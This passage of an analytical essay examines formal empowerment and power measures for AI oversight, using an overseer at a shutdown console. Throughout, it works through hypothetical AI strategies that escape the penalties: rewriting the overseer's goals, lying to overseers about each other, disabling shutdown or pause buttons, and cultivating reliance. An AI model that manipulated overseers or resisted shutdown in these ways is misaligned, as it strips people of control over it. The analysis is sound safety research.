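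*Model-Based Soft Maximization* shows how a designer could include a person's false beliefs. For each goal, the paper calculates the person's own expectation of success, which determines how she acts, and the system's estimate of her chance of success when she acts that way. A false belief can lower the system's estimate without lowering her expectation. The published formulas cover only beliefs about what other people will do and what the system has committed itself to, so a designer would have to add beliefs about buttons.

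Deception about other facts registers only if the list includes a goal that the deception would keep the person from reaching. A faked report that hides harm to customers doesn't change whether the overseer would reach any of the four goals in the table, because an overseer who wanted a shutdown for its own sake would still press the button. Suppose the designer adds a fifth goal, that no customer comes to harm. With an accurate report, the overseer would reach it by shutting the system down, so she has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. With the faked report, she would press continue and fail, which leaves her with 2 bits.

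Rewriting her goal changes none of the values. The formula measures how well she would do if she wanted a shutdown, and in that case she would still press the right button. It weights every goal equally before and after the conversations. When the system plans ahead in *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, it also assumes that people's goals are fresh random draws, whatever it has said to them. The calculation therefore cannot represent a conversation that makes one goal more likely.

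The row about habit is difficult to apply when the model is built from data, because a change in habit can look the same as a change in goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, a person acts partly from habit and partly by weighing the options. Suppose the overseer used to shut projects down and now nearly always presses continue. Her measured power falls sharply if the designer attributes the change to habit, but not at all if the designer attributes it to a new goal. Her recorded presses may fit both explanations equally well. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating people's goals partly because behavior doesn't uniquely identify those goals.

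Asking her to shut the system down as a drill could show whether she is acting from habit or from a new goal. If she is acting from habit, she might reach for the wrong button, but if she has a new goal, she would shut it down easily. The drill would help a designer build the model correctly, but in a correct model she has 2 bits of empowerment after her goal is rewritten.

### When false beliefs increase people's power

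A measure that includes people's beliefs can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal analysis, that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less total power.

Suppose two overseers take turns watching the system, and each stays late only if she thinks the other has gone home. If each independently stays on half the evenings, nobody is there on a quarter of them. The system could tell each overseer that the other has left. Both would then stay, and the chance that someone is there to shut it down would rise from 75 to 100 percent.

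Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's power as the system measures it. The overseers would probably disagree with this once they met in the corridor. The argument also depends on the measure being correct, but Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss some aspects of power.

They suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe others will do and what the system's model predicts. This would discourage the lie to the two overseers, since each believes the other has left when both are staying. It would also give the system a reason to share its predictions.

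However, some lies become true because people believe them. Suppose a shutdown needs two people to press a button at the same time, and each expects the other to hold back. If the system tells each that the other is about to press, both press. Their beliefs match what happens, so the penalty is zero. Here the lie helps them, but the same method could get them both to press continue instead. The penalty also doesn't cover goal rewriting, because an overseer with a new goal may still have perfectly accurate beliefs about her colleagues.

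### A button that nobody wants to press

Heitzig and Potham also analyze a system that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Working buttons add to a person's power, but she loses the system's help while it is paused, and permanently if she destroys it. In one calculation, she has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. If there is more than a negligible chance that she will press destroy, the system disables that button. It leaves the pause button enabled only if the chance that she will press it at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

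The analysis treats these chances as fixed, but a system might be able to influence them. Under the same formulas, the system does best when both buttons work and the person never presses either. A system whose model included its own influence on her would therefore have a reason to talk her out of using them. Changing her goal would keep the system running, which would raise her expected power later, though not immediately.

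### Giving likely goals more weight

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise between empowering people and inferring their goals. The system would start out ignorant of people's goals, update its estimate as it watched them, and give likely goals more weight. They suggest that a designer could adjust how quickly the system learns and forgets, to make it something between an assistant that only empowers the person and one that only pursues the person's inferred goal.

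At the console, one can write this version as

$$I_P(s)=\log_2\Big(4\sum_g P(g)\,C^{g}(s)^2\Big),$$

where $P(g)$ is the estimated probability of each goal. The factor of 4 is the number of goals, so equal probabilities give the original measure. Suppose the estimate is correct and puts 90 percent on shutting down and 3.3 percent on each of the others.

| Situation | Power with weighted goals |
|---|---|
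| All buttons work, original goal | 2 bits |
| All buttons work, rewritten to favor continue | 2 bits |
| Shutdown button broken, original goal | −1.32 bits |
| Shutdown button broken, rewritten to favor continue | 1.95 bits |

The weights strongly protect a goal the person currently holds. The penalty for cutting the shutdown wire is now 3.32 bits instead of 0.42. But the system can avoid nearly all of this penalty by changing her goal first. Changing her goal incurs no penalty because all her buttons still work, and cutting the wire afterwards incurs only 0.05 bits.

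If the button is already broken and the system earns a bonus for her power, it has a direct reason to manipulate her. Repairing the button would raise her power from −1.32 to 2 bits, and rewriting her goal would raise it to 1.95, so the system would rewrite her goal whenever the repair took noticeably more effort. This is another instance of the contented slave problem. Basing the weights on the goals she held before the system influenced her would prevent it, but would turn the measure into a starting-goal measure.

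Even without estimated weights, the list of goals affects how well the measure protects each one. Heitzig and Potham warn that someone could manipulate the measure through this list, for example by including many more variations of some goals than of others. Suppose a designer lists 100 options, all of which the overseer can choose: 97 ways of continuing, plus revise, pause and shut down. Losing the shutdown button then reduces her power from $\log_2 100$ to $\log_2 99$, or by about 0.015 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The result would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

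### An advisor that can only talk

Oberman starts from the hope that an AI system is safe if it can only give advice, because people are free to ignore it. In his model, how much of the advice a person follows changes over the course of the relationship, and the advisor's own messages drive the change:

$$\Pr(x'\mid x,m)=\varepsilon\,D(x'\mid x,m)+(1-\varepsilon)\,T_0(x'\mid x),$$

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon-\delta\varepsilon+\eta(m)\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

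The first line gives the probability that the world moves from state $x$ to state $x'$. With probability $\varepsilon$, her current reliance, the person does what the message $m$ recommends, which leads to the outcomes in $D$. Otherwise she does what she would have done alone, which leads to the outcomes in $T_0$. The second line gives her reliance in the next round, $\varepsilon'$. Each message closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between her reliance and 1, and reliance fades at rate $\delta$. If every message has an $\eta$ of 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, it grows from 0 to 0.63 in a hundred rounds.

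Oberman's measure of a person's power, what she can *guarantee* herself whatever the advisor tells her, has this exact form:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

Here $u$ is a possible goal, $\pi$ is the person's plan and $\sigma$ is the advisor's way of choosing messages. The person picks the plan that does best against the most harmful messages. Her power is the collection of values she achieves this way, one for every possible goal.

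If the overseer follows a system's advice 30 percent of the time, she can still guarantee any of the four outcomes with probability 0.7, even in the worst case, where the system always recommends the wrong button. With those four probabilities, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives 0.97 bits, down from 2. If she follows the advice half the time, the formula gives 0 bits.

Oberman proves that more reliance never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever her goal. So any measure that can't rise when all these guarantees stay level or fall can't rise with reliance either. The proof works because an advisor she relies on more can imitate one she relies on less. Suppose her reliance rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The advisor can use the extra 0.2 to recommend what she was going to do anyway, which lets it reproduce everything it could have done at 0.3. The worst it can do at 0.5 is therefore at least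 as bad.

This argument depends on the *echo* assumption that, for anything the person could do, the advisor has messages that recommend it and lead to the same results. In Oberman's example where this fails, an advisor can only say "do B" but benefits when the person does A. Relying more on the advisor then reduces its power, because the person becomes more likely to do B. Echo is realistic for a language model, which can recommend almost anything in words, but it may fail for a warning light.

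### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman's approval-seeking advisor builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen, because the later gains in approval exceed the initial loss only in the longer session. The advisor loses 0.1 of approval with its first reliance-building message. The later gains, discounted by 5 percent a round, total about 0.097 in a fifteen-round session and 0.102 in a sixteen-round one.

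If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, Oberman's formulas imply that the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop. By then the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time, and the remaining gain is too small to justify continuing. An advisor that discounts each round by only 1 percent continues until the person follows the advice about 90 percent of the time.

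A check before launch can't prevent this, because reliance grows afterwards. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on reliance limits the loss of guaranteed value from then on, as long as the conversation can't raise the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough, for instance by wiping the advisor's memory, removes the reason to build reliance. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost. Even with reliance capped at 5 percent, an advisor that always pushes toward an irreversible bad outcome has about a 95 percent chance of causing it within 60 rounds.

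A penalty for lost guarantees could also discourage building reliance. In Oberman's example, the person's guaranteed loss in each round equals her reliance. By the same calculation, a penalty of at least 0.47 times that loss would remove any gain from building reliance, even in an endless relationship. The designer would have to measure reliance, which is harder than checking whether a button works.

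The penalty would also apply to good advisors. Oberman describes an advisor that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person does as well as she would alone, but her guarantee falls as she relies on the advisor more, because she couldn't resist if the advice became bad. Oberman accepts this result and connects it to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. A designer who adopts the penalty would therefore discourage some useful trust, such as an overseer's reliance on an accurate fault detector.

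The guarantee may also be too low for people who think about the advice they get. A driver told to take an unusual turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman's model excludes this kind of response. He shows that being able to respond this way never lowers a person's guarantee, but he does not determine whether such a person's guarantee always falls as her reliance grows.

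### Why Oberman leaves changing wants aside

Changing the overseer's goals doesn't change these guarantees. If she follows 30 percent of the advice, she can guarantee a shutdown with probability 0.7 both before and after the system changes what she wants. Oberman also defines an index of disempowerment that scores outcomes by the person's initial goal, but it assumes she still pursues that goal as well as she can. An overseer who has stopped caring about her customers has no intention of protecting them, but the index would still score her as if she were protecting them.

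Oberman is explicit that his model covers changes in a person's reliance but not in her wants, though he writes of both that "neither drift is felt as a loss". The model represents only the state of the world and the person's reliance, and its definition of power assumes that she has a single, fixed utility.

Oberman relates the omission in his model to a long debate in political science. Robert Dahl defined power as getting people to do what they otherwise would not do, which corresponds to reliance in the model. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, which corresponds to the falling guarantees. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, so that they have no grievance to report. Oberman says this third kind of power acts on a part of the person that his model leaves out, and he leaves defining and measuring it to future work.

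Extending the model to cover messages that change what a person wants would take an equation for that change and a choice of which goal to use in the index of loss. The index scores the result against a goal, so if the person's goal can change, someone has to decide whether to use the old one, the new one or some combination of the two.

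## Counting the person's future desires among their options

The proof that rewriting a person's goal incurs no penalty assumes that the goal is not part of the state, but a designer could drop that assumption. The overseer's goal is a physical fact about her brain, so a detailed enough model of the world would include it. "The system is off and she cares about her customers" and "the system is off and she cares only about the project" would then be different states, and a measure of empowerment could count both among her options.

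### Eight states at the console

Suppose the measure covers a month. In that time the overseer presses one of her four buttons and can also think over what matters to her. Whichever button she presses, she can end the month caring about her customers or caring only about the project. Four outcomes and two desires make eight joint states:

$$\mathfrak{E}_H=\log_2(4\times 2)=\log_2 4+\log_2 2=3\text{ bits}.$$

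The third bit measures her ability to determine what she will want. The table compares several possible actions by the system against a baseline of 3 bits.

| Change | Outcomes | Desires | Joint states | Empowerment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Cut the shutdown wire | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Fix one desire permanently | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
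| Swap one desire for the other, leaving reflection intact | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Cut the shutdown wire and open up a third desire | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0 |

If the overseer's future desires count among her options, then conditioning her so that she can never care about her customers again incurs more than twice the penalty for cutting a wire. Ordinary empowerment would have stayed at 2 bits, so the system would have incurred no penalty.

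The fourth row is the original problem case. After weeks of conversation, she cares only about the project, though she could still return to her earlier goals by thinking it over. The penalty is zero even though the system has changed her goals, because she can reach all eight states and the third bit only measures whether she can change her mind.

Between these two cases, the penalty depends on how hard it is to go back. If an attempt to recover the old desire would succeed half the time, the third bit shrinks to 0.32 bits and the penalty is 0.68. If it would succeed one time in ten, the penalty is 0.95. A system under this penalty therefore has a reason to keep its manipulation reversible. This helps the overseer, because a friend might later persuade her to return to her old desire, but it helps much less if the system only needs her not to press the button this afternoon.

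The measure also has to cover a long enough period. If reflection takes a month and the measure covers a day, she can reach only four states whatever the system does to her desires, so even permanent conditioning incurs no penalty.

### The price of protecting changeability

A penalty for lost changeability also applies to good changes. Suppose the system shows the overseer accurate footage of an injured customer, and afterwards she can never again care only about the project. She has lost one of her two possible desires, so the system receives a 1-bit penalty for telling her the truth.

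She might also make up her mind permanently on her own. A starting-state baseline would penalize the system for that too, while a baseline of inaction from the start would not. Both baselines would still penalize the system for the effect of the footage, which she would never have seen if the system had done nothing.

The last row of the table shows a worse problem. The system cuts the shutdown wire and also introduces the overseer to a desire she could not have formed before, such as making a name for herself in the industry. Three outcomes and three desires make nine joint states, one more than she started with. Because desires now count, the new one cancels the penalty for cutting the wire, even though she can no longer shut anything down.

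### Can she still get the old desire back?

Relative reachability, the measure that scores each state separately, avoids this last problem because a new state can't make up for a lost one. If a designer applies it to the overseer's eight joint states and gives a state a score of 1 whenever she can reach it at all, the penalty for swapping her desires is still zero, and the penalty for fixing one permanently is 0.5.

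Relative reachability does register the swap if slower routes score less. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the score by 0.99. Before the swap, she can immediately reach the four states in which she cares about her customers. Afterwards she needs thirty days of reflection first, so each of the four scores 0.74 instead of 1, and the average loss over all eight states is about 0.13. She can now reach the other four states sooner, but this doesn't offset the loss because relative reachability ignores gains.

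However, the score measures only the delay in returning to her old desire. If she could return to it in an afternoon, the loss would be close to zero. The score also assumes that she would take the quickest route back, which raises the question of what it means to say that she can return.

Suppose a drawer in her office holds letters from customers, and reading them for a few evenings would make her care again. She is free to open the drawer but has no reason to, because only the concern she has lost would lead her to do so. The system can therefore leave the drawer unlocked with little chance that she will look inside.

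Whether a shutdown button works depends on its wiring, so a person can test it in a drill without wanting to shut the system down. It is harder to test whether she would care again if she tried, because a successful test would bring the old desire back and undo the manipulation.

The claim that a person can recover an old desire still has a clear meaning when something other than that desire would lead her to try. She might review her priorities every January, or her employer might require her to read customers' letters once a quarter. She could then recover the desire in practice, and a penalty for closing that route would protect her. But this protection depends on the routine, and a measure that counts every possible route gives the same credit to routes that nothing would lead her to take.

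### Which side of the line is she on?

Defining empowerment requires a boundary between an agent and the world it acts on. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines this boundary exactly. The agent sends actions and the environment sends observations, each drawn from a fixed set. The agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for its next action, and the environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. On this definition, the overseer's desires are inside the agent. They help determine what she does and are not among the things she acts on.

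Counting a person's desires as part of the state puts them among the things she chooses, so the chooser is now whatever part of her decides whether to reflect. Without wants of its own, that part has no reason to choose one desire over another. But any wants it has are physical facts too, and the system could rewrite them. The designer could count those wants as part of the state as well, but that would leave an even smaller chooser with the same problem.

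It also matters who causes a change of desire. Abel and colleagues define a separate quantity, *plasticity*, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence it, and they prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If the overseer's own reflection determines what she will want, the third bit counts toward her empowerment. If the system's messages determine it, she has 2 bits, and her changeability is part of the system's power over her. The formula can distinguish these cases if the model represents them separately. But people reflect on what they have heard, so after a month of conversation it may be impossible to say how much of the change came from her own reflection.

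Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related criticism of attainable utility preservation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He writes that the method treats agents as free to choose what to do, although their decisions have causes. A designer who includes a person's desires in the state accepts that those desires have causes, but must still treat the person's decision to reflect as uncaused.

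### Cannell's reason not to worry

Jacob Cannell (2022) discusses the boundary problem in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He writes that the usual formula assumes the agent is a black box outside the world that can send out any sequence of signals. Real agents are part of the world. Someone can unplug them, and there are many sequences they could never work out. For example, there is some string of characters you could type right now to take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that money as practically yours, even though you have no way to work out the string.

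He suggests counting only the states an agent is likely to reach or could feasibly reach, using a realistic model of the agent as a physical computation. He says these objections don't matter much for AI safety, because powerful AI systems "will likely need to overcome these problems regardless".

Cannell's main argument is that nearly any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so a system can help people without a detailed model of their values. He imagines two AI systems with the same design. Both predict possible futures, find a particular agent in each one and estimate how empowered that agent is. The agent is the system itself in the selfish case and humanity in the altruistic case. Any flaw in the estimate would badly impair the selfish system too, so anyone who can build a dangerous AI will already have the tools to build a helpful one.

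This argument is reasonable for unplugged wires and unguessable passwords, but it works less well for desires, which that passage of the essay doesn't mention. Suppose a designer follows the advice and models the overseer realistically. Before the conversations, the overseer cares about her customers, and afterwards she cares about the project. Her own reflection would never lead her to give up either desire. A realistic count gives her four joint states both times, so the swap still incurs no penalty. Fixing her new desire permanently now incurs no penalty either, because she wasn't going to give it up.

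### Would an empowering system want to change us?

Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell considers whether a system that empowers people would try to change their brains or values, and he answers yes and no. He thinks the system could easily make early gains by using "some clever words" to steer people toward greater future empowerment. Later, human minds might become the main limit on human power, and the system would then try to alter them. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest, because power is useful for almost any goal.

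In the comments, Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish between two things an AI might do on a Monday. In one case, the AI gathers resources and hands them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it brainwashes the person into wanting more power, and from Tuesday they gather more resources themselves. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans could produce the wealth more effectively than a brainwashed person. That may be true, but it only compares how efficiently the two methods produce wealth. The formula still scores both by the power the person ends up with.

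Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, compared changing values to water running downhill, with too many rivers reaching the same ocean. He said an AI that wanted only to make him powerful would gladly turn him into someone who wanted only power. Cannell answered that such an AI "has no incentive to change your long term utility function", though it might want to make people more patient.

Steiner's worry and Cannell's answer both concern a system whose only aim is human empowerment. A system penalized for reducing human empowerment also has a task, and that task can give it a reason to change the overseer's goal even if the empowerment measure does not.

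Cannell's better defense is *identity preservation*. To calculate a person's future empowerment, a system has to identify that person in the future, and someone who has died has no future empowerment. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) objected that a system enhancing people's minds would delete their desire for friendship or beauty and leave a desire for power. Cannell replied in the same post that a conservative enough model of "humanity" would rule out changing people too much. He thought any successful scheme would need such a model, because an AI could otherwise absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs.

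In the console example, this makes the penalty all or nothing. If the model no longer identifies the overseer as the same person once her goal has changed, her empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0 and the system is penalized for the full loss. If the model still identifies her as the same person, there is no penalty. Somebody has to decide how different she can become before she counts as someone else, and the system can then change her by slightly less. Steiner made much the same point, that a system searching for empowerment would treat identity as a constraint to satisfy by whatever standard it uses. Under a strict standard, people who change their own minds would also stop counting as themselves.

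Cannell also proposed giving the system a deadline. If it were built to maximize people's empowerment in 2048, its objective would not depend on how they used that empowerment in 2049, so it would have no incentive to stop them from wanting to use it. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the problem he had raised. A deadline wouldn't help the overseer, though, because her system has an incentive to influence a decision she makes before any deadline.

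### A machine that already knows what it wants

Byrnes returned to Cannell's passage on Cartesian objections in his later post on empowerment and corrigibility, which argues more generally that manipulation may have no precise definition. He read Cannell as saying that a capable AI would work out for itself what it means to avoid being manipulated, and could then apply the idea to humans.

Byrnes doubts that the idea would carry over. An AI that wants there to be paperclips will guard against manipulation in a trivial sense, because if it stopped wanting paperclips there would be fewer of them. It only has to keep its goal as it is. People are often still finding out what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation they are objecting to certain ways for that process to go. The AI "does not want self-discovery, it just wants paperclips", so it has no such process to protect.

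If a machine applied its own rule to the overseer, it would freeze her present goal, which the eight-state measure counts as a loss of 1 bit. If it instead kept every desire open to her, it would satisfy the measure but could still push her from one desire to another. She would probably want neither. She might hope to care about different things in ten years, for reasons she would find convincing, but an AI with a fixed goal gets no practice at telling those reasons from bad ones.

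In the comments, Cannell rejected this reading of his essay. He wrote that the Cartesian objections were only about technical details in the definition of empowerment. He expects powerful AI systems to have a notion of their own empowerment, but said that this alone would produce dangerous, sociopathic AI. He also agreed that any approach to alignment is more complicated because human desires can be manipulated.

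He then went further than Byrnes had asked, writing that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated" and that an AI trying to empower people might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. He considers this a tradeoff that every approach will face and that parents already face with their children. A parent who talks a teenager out of leaving school has changed what the teenager wants and kept more options open. A parent who raises a child to obey without question might keep just as many options open, so we need something other than the number of options to tell the two kinds of influence apart.

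## Judging outcomes by the goals the person began with

A designer could also exclude the overseer's desires from what counts as her options and use them to judge outcomes instead. Suppose that before the system first talks to her, she wants to shut it down. A month later she wants the project to go on, and she presses continue. This outcome satisfies her new goal but not her old one. A starting-goal measure uses the old one, but whether it registers the change depends on a second design choice.

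### What she could do and what she will do

Suppose the designer fixes shutdown as the goal and calculates how likely the overseer would be to reach it if she tried. The button works and she knows how to press it, so the probability is 1 both before and after the conversations. The loss appears only if the designer predicts what she will actually do, which is press continue.

The designer therefore has two choices, which give four combinations. The table shows each score before and after the system changes the person's goal from shutdown to continue.

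| Goals that count | What she could bring about | What will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting goal | 1 before, 1 after | 1 before, 0 after |
| All four goals | 2 bits before, 2 bits after | 2 bits before, at most 1.585 after |

Only the measures in the right-hand column register the change to the person's goal. Oberman's index of disempowerment belongs in the top-left cell because it scores outcomes by her initial goal but assumes that she still pursues it.

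The top right cell has the clearest result, a fall from 1 to 0, but this measure tracks whether the person's original wish comes true and ignores who brings that about. If an overseer starts out wanting the system to continue, the system could cut the wires behind her other three buttons and her score would stay at 1, because she would still get what she originally wanted. She would discover the cut wires only when she needed one of those buttons. The measure also requires the designer to know her starting goal, and much of empowerment's appeal was that it didn't require that kind of knowledge.

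### Four overseers instead of one

The bottom right cell avoids both problems. Suppose four overseers differ only in which of the console's four outcomes they want at the start. After the system has influenced all four, we check whether each got the outcome she originally wanted.

| The system's influence | Began with continue | Began with revise | Began with pause | Began with shut down | Score |
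|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Converts only those who want shutdown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.585 bits |
| Tries to turn everyone towards continue and succeeds half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 bits |
| Turns everyone towards continue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The scores come from the formula for goal-attainment power, which squares the four chances, adds them and takes the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham's version also covers every possible goal, but it assigns each goal after the conversations and holds it fixed. Here the person has the goal before the conversations, so the system can change it.

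In the calculation, this means keeping track of two goals. Write $g$ for the goal she began with and $h$ for the one she has now. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the chance that $g$ comes about is

$$C^{g,h}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ is attained in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the process ends in } s \text{ without it},\\ \mathbb{E}\big[C^{g,h'}(s')\mid s,h\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

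Her current goal $h$ determines what she does, and $h'$ is the goal she has one step later, which the system's messages may have changed. The starting goal $g$ never moves and does nothing except keep score. At the start the two are the same, so the measure is

$$I_0(s)=\log_2\sum_g C^{g,g}(s)^2.$$

If nothing can change a person's goal, $h$ always equals $g$ and the result is the ordinary goal-attainment power.

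This formula doesn't specify which of the four goals the real overseer has. A goal-agnostic measure can therefore register a change of goal, provided it includes a model of how goals change. The earlier proof that rewriting goals incurs no penalty doesn't apply here, because it relies on a measure that doesn't account for how the person will behave.

Using this measure in the penalty changes the system's incentives. In the earlier example, the overseer was 90 percent likely to press shut down, and rewriting her goal earned the system $1-c$ however heavy the penalty was, where $c$ was the cost of persuading her. Converting only the people who want shutdown now costs 0.415 bits, exactly as much as disabling the button, so the return is

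$$R_{\text{rewrite}}=1-c-0.415\,w.$$

Doing nothing earns the system 0.1. When the weight $w$ is above about 2.17, rewriting her goal earns less than that, even if nothing is deducted for the effort of persuasion. Protecting the button required the same weight, so raising $w$ no longer moves the system from interfering with the button to rewriting her goal.

That protection is weaker when the list of goals is long. With the earlier list of 100 goals, 97 of them ways of continuing, the penalty for converting the people who want shutdown is only about 0.015 bits. Some knowledge of the starting goal strengthens the protection. If the designer estimates before the first conversation that shutdown is 90 percent likely to be the person's goal, and never updates the estimate, then the penalty for rewriting that goal is 3.32 bits on the four-goal console.

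The hard part is modeling how goals change. The designer has to predict how a month of conversation changes someone who begins with each goal, including goals that the real overseer has never had. The persuasion experiments described earlier measured short-lived shifts in opinions and small donations, which is far less than the designer has to predict. If the model wrongly assumes that people's goals are fixed, the score stays at 2 bits whatever the system tells them. An accurate model would also be a good guide to manipulating people, so a designer might not want the system itself to have it.

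### No worse off, whatever she wanted

Non-obstruction is closely related to this measure. It requires that switching an AI on leave a person no less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set. To check this, someone has to specify the plan the person would follow for each goal.

How non-obstruction treats manipulation depends on that plan. If it is the best plan available to her, an AI that rewrites her goal passes, because the best plan for getting a shutdown still ends with a working button. If it is what someone who began with the goal of a shutdown would do once the AI started talking to her, the AI fails, because she would end up pressing continue. The second reading forbids harmful manipulation without defining manipulation, but it permits some manipulation. For example, an AI that flattered the overseer into reading the console's manual would pass, as long as she did no worse by any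 goal in the set.

Non-obstruction checks each goal separately, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. The penalty allows such offsets. Suppose the pause button works only half the time when the system arrives, so that the score is 1.70 bits. The system then repairs the button and converts everyone who wants a shutdown, which brings the score to 1.585 bits. With a starting-state baseline, the penalty is 0.12 bits for a conversion that would otherwise have been penalized by 0.415 bits, whereas non-obstruction would still rule the conversion out.

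### Comparing her with the person she would have been

Max Harms, whose 2024 proposal Steven Byrnes reviews in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, compares the person's values directly. On one side are the values she is likely to have given what the AI does, and on the other the values she would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms saw that rewarding an AI for people's power would give it no reason to avoid brainwashing them, and that it would reshape their values entirely if this made them more powerful. So he multiplied the two things he wanted:

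$$\text{score}=(\text{gain in the person's power})\times(\text{similarity of her values to those under inaction}).$$

Similarity runs from 1 for identical values to 0 for values with no overlap. One version he suggests uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the overseer would have wanted shutdown with probability 0.9 and each other outcome with probability 0.033, and the system swaps her probabilities for shutdown and continue. The similarity is then about 0.06, so the system loses 94 percent of the credit for any power it gives her.

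Comparing a person's values before and after is stricter than using a starting-goal measure, which registers a change only if the outcome gets worse by the original goal. Suppose the system's small talk gives the overseer a love of sailing that never affects her work. The outcome is as good as before by all four starting goals, so only the comparison of values registers the change.

Harms called this a stopgap and said that it would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought it was worse than a stopgap, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person cares about for their own sake, and that the AI could change a person's plans. It could tell him that the store is closed, and he would stop planning to go there. It shouldn't tell him "intense stories about the suffering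 of pigs" and so change how much he cares about pigs, unless the stories counteracted some other pressure on him. He also described learning on a drive home that an accident had closed the road through a small town. He took a detour, but he wanted to get home as much as before.

Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism and added a note to the post. He still didn't think the plan would help him, because he had no good idea how to give the brain-like AI he studies a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

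The reply deals with the closed store and the closed road, but the pigs are a harder case. A documentary about how pigs live could teach a new fact to someone who has always minded animals' pain, and she would then change her plans. The same film could also lead someone who had never minded animals' pain to start minding it, which would give her a new value.

Harms himself pointed out another difficulty with the comparison with inaction. If an AI did nothing, its owner would presumably replace it with one that worked. If the replacement gradually changed people's values, the first AI could stay close to the inaction baseline only by changing them in the same way. Harms suggested imagining instead that the AI freezes just for the present moment, which resembles the baseline of inaction from the last step. This removes the incentive to imitate a replacement. But once the overseer has a new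 goal, that goal is part of the baseline, and the system has no incentive to help her return to the old one. Harms has since added a warning that the whole formalism is critically flawed.

### A good teacher scores like a manipulator

Suppose the system spends the month teaching the overseer the history of industrial accidents, accurately and with no agenda. She comes to care about the people who will use the product in ten years as well as her present customers, and she now wants to revise the project instead of shutting it down. Her starting goal is not met, so a starting-goal measure shows the same loss as if the system had worn her down with flattery. If the lessons convinced all four overseers to revise, the score would fall to 0 bits, because the measure gives teaching its lowest score when every student reaches the same conclusion.

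The penalty can even reward the system for getting the overseer to unlearn something. If the baseline assumes the system did nothing from the start, the loss continues for as long as she acts on what she learned. The system could end the loss by talking her out of the lesson, much as the agent in the conveyor belt test put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

A designer can reduce this drawback by choosing carefully what to record as the person's goal. Suppose the overseer at first wants the system to continue because she believes her customers are safe. If the designer records her goal as "continue", an accurate report that leads her to press shut down counts as a loss. If the recorded goal is "no customer comes to harm", the same report counts as a gain, because without it she would have pressed the wrong button. This applies Harms's distinction between the errand and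 the reason for it to the scoring. Teaching that helps people get what they already care about is then not penalized, while teaching that changes what they care about still is.

A starting-goal measure also fails when a person's goals change without the system's influence. Suppose the overseer wants the project to continue on Monday, but by Thursday she has thought it over, come to care about the customers, and ordered a shutdown. If the system ignores the order, she is hardly overseeing it, yet the measure finds no loss because the system still serves her Monday goal. The four-goal version has the same problem. A system that obeyed everyone's first press and ignored all later ones would score a perfect 2 bits, because each of the four would get what she wanted at the start.

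Resetting the starting goals at intervals, say at the beginning of each month, would make Thursday's order count from the first of next month, but it would also count anything the system had talked her into by then. If a system took two months to change a person's mind, no single month would show a loss, because a person who began the month wanting a shutdown would not stop wanting it before the month ended.

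### Which of her goals should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice in general. They add a "cognitive state" to the usual model of states and actions. It covers anything that affects how a person judges what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues point out that including the cognitive state in the description of the world, as the eight-state console did, doesn't settle which version of the person should do the judging.

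In one of their examples, a woman called Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her some fast food. A starting-goal measure scores the outcome by her original goal, so it rates refusing the order higher. Most people would probably want to know more before deciding which request the assistant should follow.

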